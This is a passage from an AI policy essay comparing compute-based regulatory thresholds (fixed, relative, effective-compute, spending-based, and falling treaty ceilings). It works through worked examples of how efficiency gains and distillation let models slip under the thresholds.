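MIRI's ceiling is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. In Kumar and Manning's data, 19 models had passed it by the end of 2023. MIRI's draft also sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. Aguirre would also limit computing speed to 10^20 operations a second, at which a run would need about 116 days to reach the ceiling of 10^27 operations. Miotti's speed limit is ten times lower, so the same run would take more than three years.

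*The Closing Window*, which builds on the MIRI draft, explains why governments would have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the trained model can run on a few, and no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Lowering the compute ceiling after the model had been trained would not eliminate it.

A low ceiling delays the point at which developers can train a dangerous model without exceeding it. Suppose such a model would take 10^26 operations today and the ceiling is 100 times lower, at 10^24. If efficiency improves 3× a year, that margin lasts a little over four years. At 10× it lasts two years, and at 60×, the highest estimate, about 13 months.

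Enforcing the ceiling also depends on governments finding the chips. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring starts at clusters equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a cluster of that size would need two years at full capacity to reach 10^24 operations. But if the ceiling fell to 10^23, the same cluster could pass it in ten weeks, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

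To avoid this, the agreement would restrict research that makes training more efficient. *The Closing Window* says some such restrictions would probably be necessary to hold AI development back for more than a few months. Governments could track the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier and interview them about their work. This seems very hard to verify in a country with secret military programmes, and tracking researchers would matter less once AI systems could do the research. Each reduction in the ceiling would also ban training that had been legal the year before, so governments would face the most pressure to delay when the ceiling needed to fall.

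### Three models under each proposal

Suppose three companies release models that could all give serious help with a cyberattack. The first is the largest model of the year, trained with 5 × 10^26 operations by a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI. The second is an efficient model trained with a tenth of that compute by a company that spends $500 million a year. The third is a distilled model, trained on the first model's answers with 2 × 10^24 operations by a start-up that spends $50 million a year.

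Two years later, each company releases a new model with the same abilities as its old one. Efficiency has improved 3× a year, so each new model takes a ninth of the compute. Meanwhile, the industry's largest runs have grown 5× a year, and each company's spending has grown 4× a year.

| Proposal | Line now | Covered now | Line in two years | Covered in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, or fixed filter before tests | 10^25 | Largest, efficient | 10^25 | Largest |
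| A tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | Largest, efficient (exactly on the line) | 1.25 × 10^27 | None |
| Effective compute | 10^25 | Largest, efficient | 1.1 × 10^24 | Largest, efficient |
| Company spending | $1 billion | Largest | $1 billion | Largest, efficient |
| Run-time duty | Set per task | Any model in heavy enough use | Set per task | Any model in heavy enough use |
| Falling treaty ceiling | 10^24 | All three, prohibited | 1.1 × 10^23 | All three, prohibited |

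Only the treaty reliably covers the distilled model, and it does so by banning a great deal of ordinary training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a less drastic remedy of counting the compute of the model that supplied the answers. The start-up's first model would then total slightly over 5 × 10^26 operations, and every compute threshold in the table would cover it. But the start-up may not know how much compute the larger model took.

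The results for effective compute and the treaty also assume that officials know how fast methods are becoming more efficient. If they lower the thresholds 3× a year while methods improve 10× a year, the efficient company's second model takes 5 × 10^23 operations and falls below the effective-compute threshold. The start-up's second model takes 2 × 10^22 operations, which the treaty would allow.

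The relative threshold covers none of the later models because it is designed to exempt developers who are well behind the frontier. As the leaders spend more, once-exceptional amounts of compute become routine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one site could do that many runs in a month, a rate that would allow more than one run of 10^25 operations every day. Effective-compute thresholds and treaty ceilings fall instead, because a cyberattack is just as damaging when the model used is cheap and two years behind the best.

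In the example, the relative and effective-compute thresholds start five times apart and end more than 1,100 times apart. The two-bound test for computer exports left some room for a single limit, but these thresholds leave none. Kumar and Manning therefore say the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Legislators who worry about both could use two thresholds, with demanding duties above the rising one and a brief notice or test above the falling one. The group above the falling threshold would grow every year, so its duties would have to be very light.

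### Whether any compute threshold can be repaired

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating helps much. They argue that even an expert agency that revised the threshold regularly would be using a worse and worse proxy as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the objection to thresholds that adjust over time, because these still make the individual model the target of regulation. Caputo (2025) adds that governments would lose their advance warning. While progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, officials could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do by watching who was buying the chips.

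Counting compute is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release or a new model designed by an AI that was itself over the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count repeated computation and abandoned branches of a project, since leaving them out would let developers hide much of their work. That rule is sensible, but three states could adopt three different rules, and a model could then be covered in California but not in New York.

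The usual reply is that a filter only has to be roughly right. If it catches a harmless model, an official spends two weeks finding that out, so few of these objections matter much. Compute is also still easier to estimate in advance than the alternatives. Ansari lists many of the same faults but would keep training thresholds as a first screen.

This reply works for models that the filter catches by mistake but not for those it misses, because no later test corrects the error. Distillation and run-time reasoning mostly cause the filter to miss models. A regulator could therefore set the filter low and also require a test of any model that scores no more than a year behind the best, whatever its compute. DeepSeek's R1 was probably below the European threshold, but its published scores would have qualified it for testing.
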